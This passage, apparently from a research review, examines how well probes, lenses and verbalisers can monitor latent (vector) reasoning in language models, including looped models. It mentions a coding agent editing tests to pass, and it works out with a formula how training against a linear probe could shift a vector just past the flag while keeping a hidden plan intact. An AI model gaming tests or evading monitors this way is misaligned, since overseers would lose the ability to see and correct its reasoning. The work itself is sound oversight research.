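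This control matters more for latent reasoning than for text. A model that reasons in vectors does no random sampling between them, so its prompt and parameters determine every vector, and anything a probe finds in them could in principle be computed from the prompt. The useful comparison is therefore between equally simple tools. If a linear probe does better on the sixth vector than on the prompt, the model has computed something that the probe can read. If it does equally well on both, an overseer could look at the prompt instead.

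Even a sound probe with Ramjee's accuracy would need a second check in practice. Suppose one run in a thousand involves hidden immoral reasoning, and the probe is wrong 10.6% of the time on both kinds of run. In 100,000 runs, it would catch about 89 of the 100 such runs and wrongly flag about 10,600 others. An overseer could dismiss most of these false alarms by reading the flagged reasoning if it were text, but for continuous thoughts they would need a second tool and would have no text to check it against.

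### Reading repeated layers

A looped model still writes tokens, so an overseer can use both its text and its hidden states. Looping might make the hidden states slightly easier to monitor, because the same layer runs several times and a tool can compare one pass with the next. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes that rank several candidate answers. The probes ranked a correct answer first in 62.7% of cases on the looped model Ouro and in 54.4% on MiniCPM, an ordinary 40-layer model. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to looping, because the two models also differ in training data, width and many other respects. It concludes that looping doesn't make the information the probes use readable, but does show on which pass it appears.

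The practical benefit was smaller than the scores suggest. A probe run before the model answered added nothing measurable to a baseline that only checked how often the model's finished answers agreed with one another. Monitoring studies could use this simple baseline as a control. Before relying on hidden states, an overseer should check whether comparing answers from several runs works as well.

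In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning inside Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Lu, Yang and colleagues found evidence against such reasoning, and also against the idea that each pass gradually refines the last. The words the lens produced became less meaningful as depth increased. This result is much less encouraging than the one for Coconut and CODI, where the lens showed "30", "40" and "70" in order.

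Training is a plausible reason for the difference. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions to school maths problems, whereas nothing in Huginn's training required a particular pass to correspond to a particular written step.

### Would the vectors stay readable?

Other evidence links readability to training on written reasoning. In the forum post *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, tuned lenses trained on ordinary text tokens worked better on CODI's vectors than lenses trained on the vectors themselves. The post suggests that the vectors stay close to the model's representations of text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say their results may be an artefact of training on worked solutions, and expect that standard tools might fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pre-training. Cywinski and colleagues expect more alien vectors from models trained by reinforcement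 learning alone, with no written reasoning to imitate.

Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, have since removed the need for written reasoning on some small tasks. They train a model on gradually harder problems, starting with easy ones, and supervise only the answers. On parity (whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones), graph search and adding long numbers, the resulting vectors worked at least as well as those from methods that need intermediate steps.

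Nothing in this method ties a vector to the way a person would explain the step. The vectors might still be simple, because Gatmiry and colleagues show in theory that, on parity, the model's attention settles on whichever earlier thoughts make the next one easiest to predict. Simple steps would be easier to work out by experiment, but an overseer might have to do so without a lens that turns the vectors into words.

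The models in these experiments were small. They used a handful of vectors for problems with a few steps, and many of their answers didn't depend on the vectors at all. The experiments therefore can't show how readable a thousand vectors would be if a model needed them to plan an attack on a computer network. The successes came mostly from arithmetic, where each step has one correct result that is often a single token. No single token would express the coding agent's reason for editing a test. On common-sense questions, the closest of these tasks to ordinary reasoning, the lens and the decoder found almost nothing useful.

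Larger models could also be easier to monitor in one respect. Anthropic's verbaliser started as a copy of the model it describes, so a more capable model provides a more capable verbaliser. None of the experiments on continuous thoughts described here used a tool of that quality. SIM-CoT's decoder may therefore have failed mainly because it was too weak, rather than because the vectors are hard to interpret.

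Researchers now have a better looped model to test. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token and is small enough to run on a laptop. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it resolves 48.2% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, more than any other open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The announcement discusses monitorability separately, including how well the model works without written reasoning and how easy it is to monitor as an agent. Because anyone can download the parameters, outsiders can repeat Fatima's controls on a model that does real coding work.

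Training is a more serious threat to readability than size. Suppose a developer uses a linear probe to catch the agent's plans to edit tests, and then penalises the agent in training whenever the probe fires. The probe flags a vector $z$ when $w \cdot z + b$ is above zero. The smallest change that avoids a flag is to move the vector to

$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

or just beyond. In GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, this changes the vector along one direction and leaves the other 767 as they were, so the plan could survive almost intact. A model that hides a plan from a text monitor has to change its words, and the change might interfere with its work. Training can also adjust continuous thoughts directly, which it can't normally do with sampled tokens.

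Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier research in which such attacks defeated monitors of hidden states, though probes that weigh many positions were reportedly harder to defeat. They didn't test this on their own models, and they leave open whether latent reasoning would still reveal a hint after reinforcement learning. Text is also vulnerable to training, as Google's small run showed. No published experiment has put the same pressure on written and latent reasoning and compared how much harder each became to monitor, so the claim that the effect would be worse for vectors rests on the argument above.

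Ferreira and colleagues suggest that designers could make models monitorable from the start by mixing written and latent reasoning, or by reserving some vectors for information a monitor needs. But a reserved vector would have the same weakness as SIM-CoT's decoder unless the model also had to use that vector to do the task.

*Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, recommends investing in newer oversight techniques as fallbacks in case current ones get worse. Probes and verbalisers can serve as fallbacks for a model that reasons in text, and researchers can use the text to find out when these tools are wrong. If a model reasons only in vectors, the same tools would be the main source of evidence about its reasoning, and their mistakes would be much harder to notice.
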